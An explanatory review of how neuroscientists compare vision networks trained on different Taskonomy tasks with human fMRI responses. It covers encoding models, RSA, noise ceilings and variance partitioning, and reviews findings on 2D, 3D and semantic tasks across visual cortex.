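# Task-based brain alignment: do networks trained on different vision and language tasks predict brain responses differently?

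## How a task-trained network is compared with a brain

In research on task-based brain alignment, computational neuroscientists use artificial neural networks as models of the brain and test how much the task a network learned affects how well it predicts brain responses. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, arranged in layers that each transform the previous layer's output. Training adjusts the weights until the program does a task well.

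Two networks of the same design can be trained on different tasks, for example one to mark the edges in a photograph and the other to name the scene, such as a kitchen or a street. A researcher shows a photograph to a volunteer in an MRI scanner and passes the same photograph through both networks. From each network's internal activity, the researcher tries to predict how strongly every small patch of the volunteer's visual cortex responded. The edge network might predict better at the very back of the head, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and the scene network might predict better further forward. If the networks differ only in their *task objective* (what a network is trained to do, expressed in its training loss, the error score that training reduces), then the objective explains why one predicts a brain area better than the other.

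Neuroscientists compare networks trained on different tasks with the brain to find out what each brain area does. In *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks*, Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues (2021) criticised earlier studies for comparing either many networks with a few regions or the whole visual brain with a single network, usually one trained to categorise objects. Wang, Tarr and Wehbe (2019) argued in *Neural Taskonomy* that object categorisation is so general a task that a network trained on it may carry almost any information about an image, so its success at predicting an area is weak evidence of what the area represents. Networks trained on narrower tasks let researchers test more specific hypotheses.

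The comparison can also be used to study the network. The activity inside a network is a long list of unlabeled numbers, and a map of the brain areas those numbers predict is one clue to what the network has learned to represent. Both uses have drawn some interest outside neuroscience. The proposals in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) include using task-trained networks to infer the brain's loss functions and using neuroscientific methods to interpret opaque AI systems.

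### Predicting voxels with ridge regression

The brain data usually come from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity. It measures them in voxels, which are small blocks of brain tissue. Chang, Pyles and colleagues (2019) scanned four graduate students for *BOLD5000, a public fMRI dataset while viewing 5000 visual images*. Three of the students completed all sixteen sessions, about twenty hours of scanning each. They viewed 4,916 different pictures: 1,000 indoor and outdoor scenes, 2,000 photographs of several objects in context, and 1,916 photographs that mostly show one object. The participants pressed a button to rate how much they liked each picture. Trials were ten seconds apart because the blood response is slow, and responses to successive pictures would otherwise overlap.

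Wang and colleagues used three of these participants, and their procedure is typical. They passed every picture through a network and read off the activity of one layer, which gave 2,048 numbers, or features, per picture. For each voxel they then fitted an encoding model: a regression, usually linear, that predicts the voxel's response from the features. Let $y$ be the voxel's responses to the $n$ training pictures and $X$ the table of features, with one row per picture and one column per feature. Ridge regression, the standard choice, finds the weights $b$ that minimise

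$$\|y - Xb\|^2 + \lambda\|b\|^2 .$$

The left-hand term is the squared prediction error, and the right-hand term is a penalty on large weights, with strength $\lambda$. The solution is $b = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$. As Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, ordinary regression has to invert the matrix $X^\top X$, whose eigenvalues measure how much the pictures vary along each direction in feature space. When features correlate, as they always do for natural images, some eigenvalues are tiny. Inverting an eigenvalue of 0.01 gives a factor of 100, and noise along that direction swamps the prediction. With $\lambda = 1$, the factor is 1/1.01, or about 1. Adding 1 to an eigenvalue of 1,000 barely changes it. The penalty thus damps the directions in which the pictures vary little and leaves those in which they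 vary a lot nearly unchanged. It also makes the problem solvable when there are more features than pictures. Ordinary regression then has infinitely many solutions, most of which predict new data poorly.

The penalty $\lambda$ must be strong enough to keep the model from fitting noise but weak enough to let it use the real signal. Researchers choose it by cross-validation, fitting the model with each candidate value on part of the training data, checking it on the rest, and keeping the value that predicts best. Wang and colleagues did this separately for each voxel with seven splits. The method has changed little since. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) first compresses the features to the components that carry 99% of their variance, then fits one ridge regression per voxel, trying twenty penalty values.

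Then comes the test on pictures that played no part in the fitting. The accuracy of a linear encoding model on such held-out stimuli goes by the name of linear predictivity. Researchers report it as a correlation $r$ between predicted and measured responses, or as the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\|y - \bar{y}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the voxel's mean response. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time, and negative values are possible when the model does worse than that. Correlation is the more forgiving score, since it ignores errors of scale and offset. To judge whether a score beats chance, Wang and colleagues shuffled the responses 5,000 times and recomputed the correlation.

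*The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) notes that each participant is a complete replication, because the held-out test uses only that person's data. This is why such studies can rely on three or four heavily scanned people. For continuous stimuli such as films and speech, the framework includes each feature several times at different delays, so that the regression can estimate the lag of the blood response.

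### The noise ceiling

Scores of this kind look dismal. A correlation of 0.2 means that the model accounts for at most 4% of the variance. But the same person shown the same picture twice does not give the same response, and no model that looks only at the picture can predict the part that changes. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that noise. If researchers show each picture $n$ times and average the responses, the ceiling on $R^2$ in its simplest form is

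$$\frac{S^2}{S^2 + N^2/n},$$

with $S^2$ the variance that the pictures cause and $N^2$ the variance of the noise in a single showing. Suppose the noise variance is four times the signal variance. With one showing the ceiling is 1/(1+4) = 0.20, and with four showings it is 1/(1+1) = 0.50. A model with an $R^2$ of 0.15 has captured three quarters of what there was to explain in the one case and less than a third in the other. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) is a recent example of the approach, with the noise term corrected for how often each person saw each image.

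Only 113 of the pictures in BOLD5000 were shown more than once, and Wang and colleagues worked with responses to single showings. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Neural Taskonomy* (2019), a reviewer objected that without a ceiling nobody could tell how adequate the models were, and suggested predicting one participant's brain responses from another's. The published version includes that estimate. The average correlation across the brain was 0.093, 0.093 and 0.112 for the three participants, including many voxels that don't respond to pictures. Wang and colleagues concluded that their networks came close to the ceiling wherever they predicted significantly. This ceiling is weaker than one based on repeats, because the responses used as the predictor are themselves noisy and a good enough model could exceed it.

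### Comparing distances: representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does without a weight for every feature. It characterises a brain region or a network layer by how far apart it places each pair of stimuli, which Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe as a record of the distinctions that a representation emphasises and those that it plays down. Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, set out the steps:

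1. Choose a set of images and obtain the activity pattern for each one, from a network layer or from the voxels of a brain region.
2. For every pair of images, compute a dissimilarity: 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two patterns.
3. Put the results in a square table with one row and one column per image. The table is symmetrical, so keep only the half below the diagonal.
4. Do the same for the other system, and correlate the two half-tables by rank (Spearman's correlation).

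Suppose the images are a kitchen, a bedroom and a street. A brain region's responses might differ by 0.5 for the kitchen and bedroom, 0.8 for the bedroom and street, and 0.9 for the kitchen and street. A scene network gives 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 for the same pairs. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. An edge network gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, with the last value lowest because this kitchen and street have similar outlines. The order is reversed, so the rank correlation is −1. Real studies have many more pairs. Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues used fMRI responses from 16 people to 50 photographs of indoor scenes, which makes 1,225 pairs.

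They also replaced the rank correlation in the last step with a small regression that predicts the brain region's distances from the distances in the network's last two encoder layers, and used the resulting $R^2$ as the score. They applied this to each region of interest (a brain area marked out in advance and analysed as a unit), and also moved a small window voxel by voxel across the cortex, ranking all the networks at each position. Of 25 candidate regions, they kept the 15 whose noise ceilings were high enough, meaning that responses were consistent enough across people.

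RSA and ridge regression can give different results for the same network. Ridge regression can weight some features heavily and others close to zero for each voxel, so a network scores well if its features contain the right information in a linearly readable form. Basic RSA doesn't reweight the features, so those that dominate the network's activity also dominate the score.

### The Taskonomy networks

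Much of the visual work in this field uses networks built for a computer vision study, *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018). *Taskonomy* examined how visual tasks relate to one another, so that engineers could reuse what a network had learned for one task to train it for another with less labelled data. Its dataset contains 4 million images of indoor scenes from about 600 buildings, with labels for every task on every image. Some of its 26 tasks, such as edge detection, need only a simple filter slid across the image. Others depend on the geometry of the room, such as estimating depth, the direction each surface faces (surface normals) or vanishing points. Others concern meaning, such as naming the scene or the objects in it.

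Each network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the image into a compact set of features and has the same architecture for every task (ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time). The decoder turns those features into the answer and has to vary, because tasks need different kinds of output, such as a depth map or a scene label. The training settings were the same for every task.

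To find out how tasks relate, Zamir and colleagues froze an encoder trained on one task, such as estimating surface normals, and trained a small readout on top of it to do another, such as estimating depth. If the readout did well, the features for normals contained the information needed for depth. They kept the readout small and gave it 8 to 120 times less data than the original networks had, so that it would test whether the information was easy to extract. A large enough readout could recover almost anything, because all the information is already in the raw image. This also matters for brain comparisons.

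Error scores for different tasks are not on a common scale, so Taskonomy compared source tasks in pairs. For each target task, it calculated the share of test images on which source task $i$ gave a better result than source task $j$, put these win ratios in a matrix, and ranked the sources by their values in the matrix's principal eigenvector. It then used an optimisation to pick the best set of source tasks for a given labelling budget. The study required about 3,000 transfer networks and 47,886 hours of GPU time.

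Zamir and colleagues grouped the tasks by how they transfer to others and found four intuitive clusters: 2D tasks, 3D tasks, tasks with a low-dimensional geometric answer such as vanishing points, and semantic tasks. The resulting map hardly changed when they varied the size of the networks or the amount of transfer data. RSA between the networks, which involves no further training, also separates the 2D, 3D and semantic groups. Surprisingly, transfer worked better from surface normals to depth than from depth to surface normals, even though normals can be computed from depth by taking a derivative.

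Taskonomy networks attracted neuroscientists because they make it possible to vary the training task while controlling for other differences. According to Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues, a network's final weights depend on its architecture, its training images, its learning procedure and the function for which it is optimised. Suppose a researcher downloads an edge detector from one laboratory and a scene classifier from another, and the classifier predicts some brain area better. The task could explain the result, but the classifier may also be larger, or its training images may have included landscapes while the edge detector's showed only city streets. With Taskonomy networks, and with features taken only from the shared encoder, the first three factors are constant and only the objective differs.

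The control is good but incomplete. Zamir and colleagues computed the correct answers for geometric tasks from 3D scans of the buildings. They had no such source for scene and object labels, so they used the output of existing recognition systems, which had an error rate below 7% in a user check. Knowledge from outside the shared images therefore reaches the semantic networks through their labels, but not the edge network. The comparison also depends on the choice of layer. Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues used the last two layers of the encoder after an analysis showed that these were the most task-specific. That is sensible if the aim is to contrast tasks, but it means that they compared the networks where they differ most.

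### Splitting the explained variance

Suppose network A, trained on one task, explains 0.20 of the variance in a region's responses, and network B, trained on another, explains 0.18. The two networks may be explaining the same part of the response, so we can't conclude that the region has much to do with A's task and little to do with B's. Variance partitioning separates the variance both networks explain from the variance only one explains. It does this by fitting a third model that takes both sets of features as input and comparing its score with the other two. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* (Lin, Naselaris and colleagues, 2024) gives the unique variance of A as the joint score minus the score of B alone.

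Say the joint model explains 0.22. Then:

| Part of the response | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Only A explains it | 0.22 − 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Only B explains it | 0.22 − 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Either explains it equally well | 0.20 + 0.18 − 0.22 | 0.16 |

Nearly three quarters of what the two networks explain is explained by both. A's lead of 0.02 comes entirely from the small parts that only one network explains, because the shared part, whatever its size, adds equally to both scores. A ranking of networks by score doesn't show how much they share.

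The method works the same way for language, and for RSA, where distance tables replace features. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) applies the same subtraction to groups of features from inside a language model. But a joint model has more weights to fit from the same data and may overfit. If the joint score in the example were 0.17 instead of 0.22, A's unique share would be −0.01, even though an amount of variance can't be negative. Lin and colleagues found that joining two feature sets side by side often lowers the score, and proposed fitting a separate model to each set and then fitting a weighted average of their predictions.

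The unique share can also come out too large. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that this can happen through suppression, in which one predictor raises the joint score by cancelling irrelevant variation in a correlated predictor.

Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues note that partitioning variance among $m$ feature sets means estimating $2^m - 1$ separate shares, and they regard two or three sets as the practical limit. Eighteen networks would give 262,143 shares. Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues dealt with this by partitioning variance among only the three best networks for each region and, in a separate analysis, by averaging the distance tables within the 2D, 3D and semantic groups. Averaging can hide one strong 3D network among several weak ones.

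### From the best-predicting task to the function of an area

Researchers often want to infer that if a network trained on a particular task predicts a brain area best, the area does something like that task. Wang and colleagues write more cautiously in their methods that if a feature predicts a region well, information about it "is likely encoded in that region." Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues go further, interpreting their finding that different tasks match different areas as evidence of different computational roles. An area that holds information about depth may compute depth, or it may compute something else for which depth is useful, so showing that an area encodes information doesn't establish its computational role.

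One of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted even that the networks support conclusions about the brain. The reviewer argued that if two networks predict similar voxels and also transfer to similar tasks, this shows something about the networks, but about the brain only if the networks explain all the explainable variance. This is another reason to estimate a noise ceiling.

Even if a network's training task can in principle reveal what a brain area does, that inference could fail in a given study, most obviously because networks trained on different tasks share features. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a network trained on one task should represent only the information relevant to that task. This is too strong, because ordinary training doesn't remove unneeded information, and a network that names kitchens has to represent edges along the way. The images add correlations of their own, since kitchens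 are full of straight lines. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues describe film-watching data in which features for the objects and actions on screen significantly predicted responses in low-level visual areas. That result alone implied that these areas handle meaning, but when the researchers added simple motion features to the model, the semantic features no longer contributed to prediction there. The same problem arises between Taskonomy networks from one group. Two semantic networks explain much the same variance, so each has a small unique share when the other is included, and Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues declined to say which was better in such cases.

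Networks trained with identical settings can still differ in how well they learn their tasks, and this is hard to see from the brain data. Zamir and colleagues compared each network with a statistically informed guess and counted the share of test images on which the network did better. The share was 100% for 2D edges and denoising, 97.0% for scene classification, 92.3% for depth, and only 78.7% for surface curvature. Two of the tasks that take several images as input, which the brain studies leave out, scored below 70%. These rates are not strictly comparable, because a good guess is harder to beat on some tasks than on others. Still, curvature had the lowest rate among the single-image tasks that Zamir and colleagues listed, and it was the only feature set for which Wang and colleagues found no significant prediction across their regions of interest. The visual cortex may have no use for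 curvature, but it is equally possible that the curvature network never learned its task well enough to be a fair test.

Finally, the measure may be too flexible. Researchers prefer linear models because of this worry. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues observe that an image's pixels contain its meaning in the sense that some complicated function could extract it, so a nonlinear regression from pixels might predict a semantic area without showing anything about how that area represents the image. A linear model can use only information that is explicit in the features. But it still has 2,048 weights for every voxel, so it may find a weighted mixture of features that fits the voxel even if the network doesn't use that mixture for its task. Networks with quite different objectives can then get nearly the same score. Even a network with random weights provides thousands of image filters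 from which to build a prediction, so Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues included one as an untrained baseline alongside their eighteen trained networks.

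## Different visual tasks match different areas of human visual cortex

The Taskonomy networks differ in little besides their training objectives. If those objectives shape the networks' representations in distinct ways, the networks should differ in which parts of visual cortex they predict best. Two groups tested this on human fMRI data at about the same time. Wang and colleagues fitted ridge regressions to the responses of three people to thousands of varied photographs. Dwivedi and colleagues applied RSA to the responses of sixteen people to fifty photographs of rooms. Both groups found that some tasks match certain areas better than other tasks do, but their results differ for several areas.

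Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex in the early visual areas at the back of the head, then travel forward along two routes. Neuroscientists link the ventral stream, which runs along the underside of the brain, with recognising things, and the dorsal stream, which runs up towards the top of the head, with space, motion and action. Three scene-selective regions respond more strongly to places than to objects. The parahippocampal place area (PPA) lies on the ventral side, the occipital place area (OPA) on the dorsal side, and the retrosplenial complex (RSC) near the midline.

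### 3D tasks in scene-selective regions

Wang and colleagues tested 21 of the networks and left out four that need several images as input. They used each network's encoder output, a 16 × 16 grid with 8 numbers at each position. This output is the same size for every task, so no network could predict better just because it had more features. They fitted a separate encoding model for each network and averaged the test correlations over the voxels in each region.

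The Taskonomy set includes 2D and 3D versions of both edge detection and keypoint detection, which picks out distinctive spots in an image. The 2D edge task detects any sharp change in the image, such as a painted stripe on a wall, while the 3D task detects occlusion edges, where one surface hides another, such as the side of a wardrobe against the wall behind it. In the early visual areas, the 2D and 3D features predicted responses about equally well. The 3D features predicted far better in the scene-selective regions OPA, PPA and RSC, and also in the lateral occipital complex, a region that neuroscientists usually associate with objects. When Wang and colleagues mapped the difference across the whole cortex, the 3D features also predicted better in areas further forward.

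This is good evidence that the training objective matters, because the networks differ in little else and the tasks are closely related. The pattern was also consistent across people. Wang and colleagues correlated prediction accuracies between each pair of participants and got 0.80, 0.90 and 0.93.

However, the networks trained on object classification and scene classification predicted responses best in every region, including the early visual areas. The best-predicting task therefore doesn't reliably show what an area does, since early visual cortex is not thought to classify objects. A more plausible explanation is that classification networks carry many kinds of information, including edges, a generality that Wang and colleagues had criticised in object categorisation. The photographs may also have favoured these two networks. All the networks learned from pictures of rooms, whereas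 BOLD5000 contains many outdoor scenes and pictures of single objects. Wang and colleagues noticed that the networks performed worse on these images, especially the outdoor scenes. The classification networks may have learned something about the world outside the rooms from their labels, which came from existing recognition systems. The case for task specificity in this study therefore depends much more on the contrast between 2D and 3D tasks than on which network predicted best.

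The mismatch between the two sets of pictures is a serious limitation, which Wang and colleagues say kept them from making more specific claims. It probably affects some tasks more than others. An edge looks much the same in a kitchen and on a beach, but a network that learned to judge depth in rooms may misjudge it on a beach. If so, the study underestimates how well 3D features can predict brain responses.

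The scores were also low, with regional averages reaching only about 0.2, partly because the scans recorded a single response to each picture. In some participants, the curvature network significantly predicted fewer than ten of about 55,000 voxels. The networks themselves may have contributed to the low scores, since Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) found in *Only Brains Align with Brains* that the Taskonomy family scored below every other model they compared with the brain.

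Wang and colleagues didn't measure unique and shared variance either, and left it for future work. Their scores are consistent with the 3D features explaining everything that the 2D features explain in OPA and more, or with the two explaining largely separate parts of the response. The prediction maps also covered voxels outside the known regions, but Wang and colleagues thought it premature to claim new functional areas without experiments designed to check them. The NeurIPS (2019) meta-review called the idea creative and the results "not particularly clear/definitive or surprising."

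### A tree of tasks built from brain predictions

Wang and colleagues also asked whether tasks that are closely related in computer vision predict the same parts of the brain. They made a table with a row for each task and a column for each voxel, and filled each cell with the test correlation, or zero if the prediction was not significant. They then compared every pair of rows by cosine similarity, which measures how similar the rows' profiles are regardless of their overall magnitude.

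With three voxels, for example, a network with correlations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 and another with 0.1, 0.05 and 0 have a similarity of 1, because their correlations are in the same proportions, although the second network's are half as large. A network with correlations of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 has a similarity of only 0.2 with either of them. The measure compares which voxels the networks predict well, but it doesn't show whether two networks that predict the same voxel well explain the same part of its response.

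Hierarchical clustering turns these similarities into a tree by repeatedly joining the two most similar tasks or branches until all are connected. Wang and colleagues compared their trees with the one Zamir and colleagues had built from transfer. In both, most of the 2D tasks grouped together, as did most of the 3D tasks, and object classification was next to scene classification. The brain-based similarities correlated at 0.94 to 0.96 across the three participants, and the trees kept their structure under a different clustering rule.

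The resemblance is rough. In the brain-based trees, curvature estimation, a 3D task, sits among the 2D tasks. Semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with a kind of object, sits next to the 3D tasks and away from the two classification tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to the low accuracy of the encoding models. The curvature network's row consists almost entirely of zeros, so a few voxels determine its place in the tree. One reviewer of their paper thought trees of this kind too brittle to support precise conclusions.

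Another reviewer raised a more basic problem. Networks trained on related tasks have similar features, so they will make similar predictions about any voxel, whatever it does. The two trees would then resemble each other even if the brain were not organised by task. This objection is sound, and it limits what the tree can show about the brain. The reviewer also asked for a randomisation test of whether the trees agree more closely than expected by chance.

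### A map from edges to surfaces to categories

According to Wang and colleagues, a 2018 preprint by Dwivedi and Roig found that OPA, a scene-selective region, matched a network trained to predict where a person could walk. Dwivedi, Bonner and Roig (2019), in *Explaining Scene-selective Visual Areas Using Task-specific Deep Neural Network Representations*, then compared 20 Taskonomy networks with early visual cortex, OPA and PPA. Early visual cortex resembled the early layers of every network but the deeper layers of only the 2D networks. This suggests that the networks' early layers are similar whatever the task, and that the training task mostly affects the deeper layers. The deeper layers of the 3D networks matched OPA best, and those of the semantic networks matched PPA best.

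When one regression included the best 2D, 3D and semantic networks, the 2D network uniquely explained 41.4% of the variance in early visual cortex, the 3D network 38.25% in OPA, and the semantic network 28.17% in PPA. These shares are large partly because averaging the brain's distance tables over all participants removed much of the noise.

Dwivedi and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to the whole of visual cortex, using 18 trained networks and one with random weights. They dropped the room-layout and vanishing-point networks because their tasks didn't group consistently with the others. The scans came from an experiment that Bonner and Epstein (2018) describe in *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*. Participants saw each room for 1.5 seconds and pressed a button if it was a bathroom, so their instructions didn't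 draw attention to edges or depth.

Dwivedi and colleagues first coloured each position in the cortex by the network that matched it best. The 2D networks matched best in early areas, the 3D networks in dorsal areas, and the semantic networks in ventral areas and some dorsal ones. Because there were so many networks to compare, they didn't test whether the best match at each position was significantly better than the second-best.

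They then ran both variance partitioning analyses, one on the three best networks and one on the averaged task groups, in 15 regions from a standard atlas. The table shows the results, with v and d marking the ventral and dorsal parts of an area.

| Region | Three best networks | Task groups with the clearest unique variance |
|---|---|---|
| V1v, V1d, V2v, V3v (early) | Edge detection, denoising, 2D segmentation | 2D |
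| V2d (early) | Mixed, with edge detection ahead | 2D, 3D and semantic |
| hV4 (middle of the ventral stream) | Mixed, with edge detection ahead | 2D |
| VO1, VO2 (ventral) | Mixed, with semantic segmentation ahead | Semantic |
| PHC1, PHC2 (ventral, near PPA) | 3D and semantic | Semantic |
| LO1, LO2 (side of the brain) | 3D and semantic | 3D and semantic |
| V3a (dorsal) | 3D and semantic | 3D |
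| V3d (dorsal) | All 3D | 3D |
| V3b (dorsal) | All 3D | 3D and semantic |

The two analyses broadly agree, but their results differ in several regions. In V3b, the three best networks were all trained on 3D tasks, while the group comparison linked the region to both 3D and semantic tasks. In PPA, a 3D keypoint network was among the three best, yet the 3D group explained no significant unique variance. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that averaging the keypoint network with weaker 3D networks diluted its contribution. In OPA, 3D tasks led in both analyses. The group map also shows an odd difference between hemispheres in the dorsal stream, where 3D tasks led in the left and semantic tasks in parts of the right.

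Dwivedi and colleagues used the individual tasks to suggest what particular brain areas might do. The 3D keypoint network finds locally important spots from object boundaries and stable surfaces, so areas whose responses it predicts may pick out places worth attending to. The 2.5D segmentation network groups parts of an image by colour and geometry, without using object categories, and this kind of grouping could help a person reach for objects or avoid obstacles. They present these ideas as hypotheses for dedicated experiments.

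This study and that of Wang and colleagues disagree most about the early areas. Dwivedi and colleagues found that 2D tasks matched these areas clearly better than other tasks did, whereas Wang and colleagues found that 2D and 3D tasks did equally well and classification did better than both. The difference in method could account for this, because ridge regression can use the few features in a classification network that carry edge information, whereas in RSA a network matches early cortex only if such information dominates its activity. The studies also used different photographs, and neither varied one factor at a time.

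### How much the best networks explain

Dwivedi and colleagues cross-validated the regression over both participants and photographs. They fitted it to the average distance table of fifteen participants for half of the photographs, and tested it on the remaining participant's distances for the other half. Across the 15 regions, the three best networks together reached an $R^2$ between 0.014 (in PHC2) and 0.27 (in V1v), with a median of 0.044 (in VO1).

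The study's main result is that these scores exceeded 60% of the explainable variance in nine regions. Dwivedi and colleagues estimated the explainable variance by predicting each person's distances from the average of the other fifteen people. This is the lower bound of the noise ceiling, so the networks may explain less than 60% of what a perfect model could. The explained variance is also small in absolute terms. VO1, one of the nine regions, had a score of 0.044. If that is more than 60% of its ceiling, the ceiling is below about 0.073, so the average of the other fifteen people explains less than 8% of the variance in one person's distances there.

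The six regions that fell short include V3d and V3b, the two whose three best networks were all 3D. The 3D part of the map therefore rests partly on regions where the networks leave much of the explainable variance unexplained. The ranking that selected the three networks also appears to have used data from all participants and all photographs, which would slightly inflate even the cross-validated scores.

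Some support for the division between dorsal and ventral areas comes from different networks and a much larger set of scans. In *3D View Prediction Models of the Dorsal Visual Stream*, Sarch, Tung and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the 3D features of a scene from a new camera position. They compared it with DINO and SimCLR, two networks whose self-supervised training (which uses targets derived from the data instead of human labels) rewards similar features for altered copies of the same 2D image. All three networks learned from the same indoor and outdoor scenes. The researchers then used the networks to predict the brain responses of eight people who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 photographs.

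The 3D network predicted OPA and the high-level parietal areas of the dorsal stream better than DINO or SimCLR did, while DINO predicted PPA and RSC better than the 3D network did. This pattern agrees with the contrast between OPA and PPA in the Taskonomy studies. But the three networks had different architectures, and only the 3D network received estimated depth maps. In high-level ventral areas, DINO predicted responses better than the 3D network did, while SimCLR tied with it. DINO and SimCLR were both trained to ignore alterations to 2D images, so the objective alone can't easily explain why only DINO did better there.

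### Why several tasks often tie

In eight of the 15 regions, one of the three best networks explained significantly more unique variance than the other two. The edge-detection network led in V1v, V1d, V2v, V2d, V3v and hV4, and the semantic-segmentation network led in VO1 and VO2. Dwivedi and colleagues named no single best network for the other seven regions, partly because similar networks reduce each other's unique variance.

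Suppose that in some region, scene classification and semantic segmentation networks each explain 0.15 of the variance alone and 0.16 together. A 3D keypoint network explains only 0.08 alone, but adding it to the other two raises the total to 0.20, so its unique share is 0.04. If semantic segmentation and 3D keypoints together explain 0.19, scene classification has a unique share of only 0.01. The 3D keypoint network then has the largest unique share of the three, although it explains the least variance alone. Dwivedi and colleagues found this kind of pattern in PHC2, where two semantic networks each had less unique variance than a 3D network.

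They interpret such regions as having several functional roles. They also suggest that a region may perform some function that is related to the best-predicting tasks but missing from the set of 18. Both are possible, and the data can't distinguish between them. A third possibility is that a region contains different groups of neurons. A voxel pools the activity of a very large number of cells, so separating these groups requires recordings from single neurons, like those in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*.

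Networks trained on different tasks may also predict brain responses equally well because training on one task produces information that is useful for another. Bonner and Epstein found an example of this using the same fifty photographs and scans. They asked a separate group of people to draw the paths they would take through each room, and used the paths to compute how much the rooms differ in where one can walk. These differences matched the responses of OPA better than those of any other region they tested. They also passed the photographs through a network trained only to classify scenes. Its fifth layer, the last of its convolutional layers, accounted for more than half of the variance in OPA that the walking paths explained. Several of its layers reached OPA's noise ceiling, a correlation of 0.30.

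A network with a semantic objective can thus match OPA as well as any model could on these data, even though 3D tasks match OPA best on the map. The choice of layer probably explains much of this discrepancy. In the scene-classification network, information about walking paths peaked in the fifth layer and declined in the last three, where the features turn into category labels. Dwivedi and colleagues compared only the last two encoder layers, which are the most task-specific, so their map shows which task's late features match each area best. A map based on each network's best layer might show smaller differences between tasks.

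Even OPA's role is open to question. *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex* reports that OPA carries information about walking routes, but that the most likely location for this information is dorsal early visual cortex.

### Three accounts of the same responses

Before anyone compared the Taskonomy networks with the brain, neuroscientists had already argued over whether scene-selective regions represent 2D, 3D or semantic information. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, tested the three accounts against one another. They scanned four people who viewed 1,386 photographs of natural scenes, and described each photograph in three ways:

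- **Fourier power**, a 2D description, measures how much fine and coarse detail an image has at each of four orientations. It has nine features.
- **Subjective distance**, a 3D description, records how far away people judged the main content to be, in five steps from under two feet to over a hundred.
- **Object categories**, a semantic description, records which of 19 kinds of thing, such as sky, furniture or land mammals, people saw in the image.

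Lescroart and colleagues fitted a regression for each description on 1,260 photographs. They tested the predictions on the other 126, which each participant had seen twelve times, so the test data were much less noisy than in BOLD5000. All three descriptions predicted PPA, OPA and RSC well. Object categories did best in PPA and OPA, and tied with distance in RSC.

Variance partitioning showed that most of the variance that any one description explained in PPA and OPA was shared by all three. Only object categories explained any unique variance, and only a little. Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good basis for favouring one account over the others. A "best task" map would have labelled both areas as semantic without showing this overlap.

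The descriptions overlap because some features of scenes tend to occur together. A photograph of a distant view tends to contain sky and buildings, and often a thin horizon, which adds fine horizontal detail. The label "sky" correlated at 0.39 with the second-farthest distance category and at 0.27 with fine horizontal detail. Lescroart and colleagues found the same link between distance and Fourier power in the photographs from two earlier studies, which had argued that scene-selective regions represent spatial properties such as size or openness. Such correlations can make regression results misleading. For example, their model of V1, the first visual area, gave a high weight to fruit and vegetables, probably because those photographs had high contrast.

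Most correlations between the three descriptions were weak, averaging 0.11 in absolute value, so Lescroart and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether these correlations could produce so much shared variance. They generated artificial responses for 761 voxels from the real features. Variance partitioning found unique variance for each description when the features had roughly random weights, but mostly shared variance when they had the weights estimated from the scans. The features that scene-selective regions respond to most strongly are the ones that tend to occur together in natural scenes.

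This weakens a map that colours each area by its best task. Such a map has sharp borders even where the networks on either side explain nearly the same variance, and a small change in the photographs could move a border. The problem is less serious for Dwivedi and colleagues than for Wang and colleagues, because the former found significant unique variance for 3D tasks in OPA and for semantic tasks in PPA. Their network features are richer than five steps of distance, so they may capture 3D structure that the simple description missed. Their photographs also contained no skies or horizons, which removes some of the links that were a problem for Lescroart and colleagues. But a result from fifty indoor scenes may not hold for the wider range of things that people see, and Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single dataset.

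Lescroart and colleagues proposed choosing photographs in which the rival features vary as independently as possible while each keeps its natural range. For the Taskonomy tasks, this would mean including photographs of flat surfaces with many sharp edges, such as posters, and of deep spaces with few edges, such as foggy valleys. They advised against filtering images or using a narrow selection, because the visual system is nonlinear and its responses to such images may not predict its responses to natural scenes.

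Later comparisons of 2D and 3D models have given conflicting answers. *Human scene-selective areas represent 3D configurations of surfaces* (Lescroart and Gallant, 2019) compared a model of 3D scene structure with a model of low-level 2D features and concluded that scene-selective areas represent the distance and orientation of large surfaces. *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model* made a similar comparison using new stimuli that separated the two kinds of feature better. Its 2D model, built from filters that respond to stripes of a given width and orientation, predicted responses in OPA, PPA and RSC better than the 3D model. One possible explanation is that the 2D model in earlier work left out some low-level features, such as motion, and the 3D model predicted responses that were due to them.

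## Task objectives tested on single neurons and on moving images

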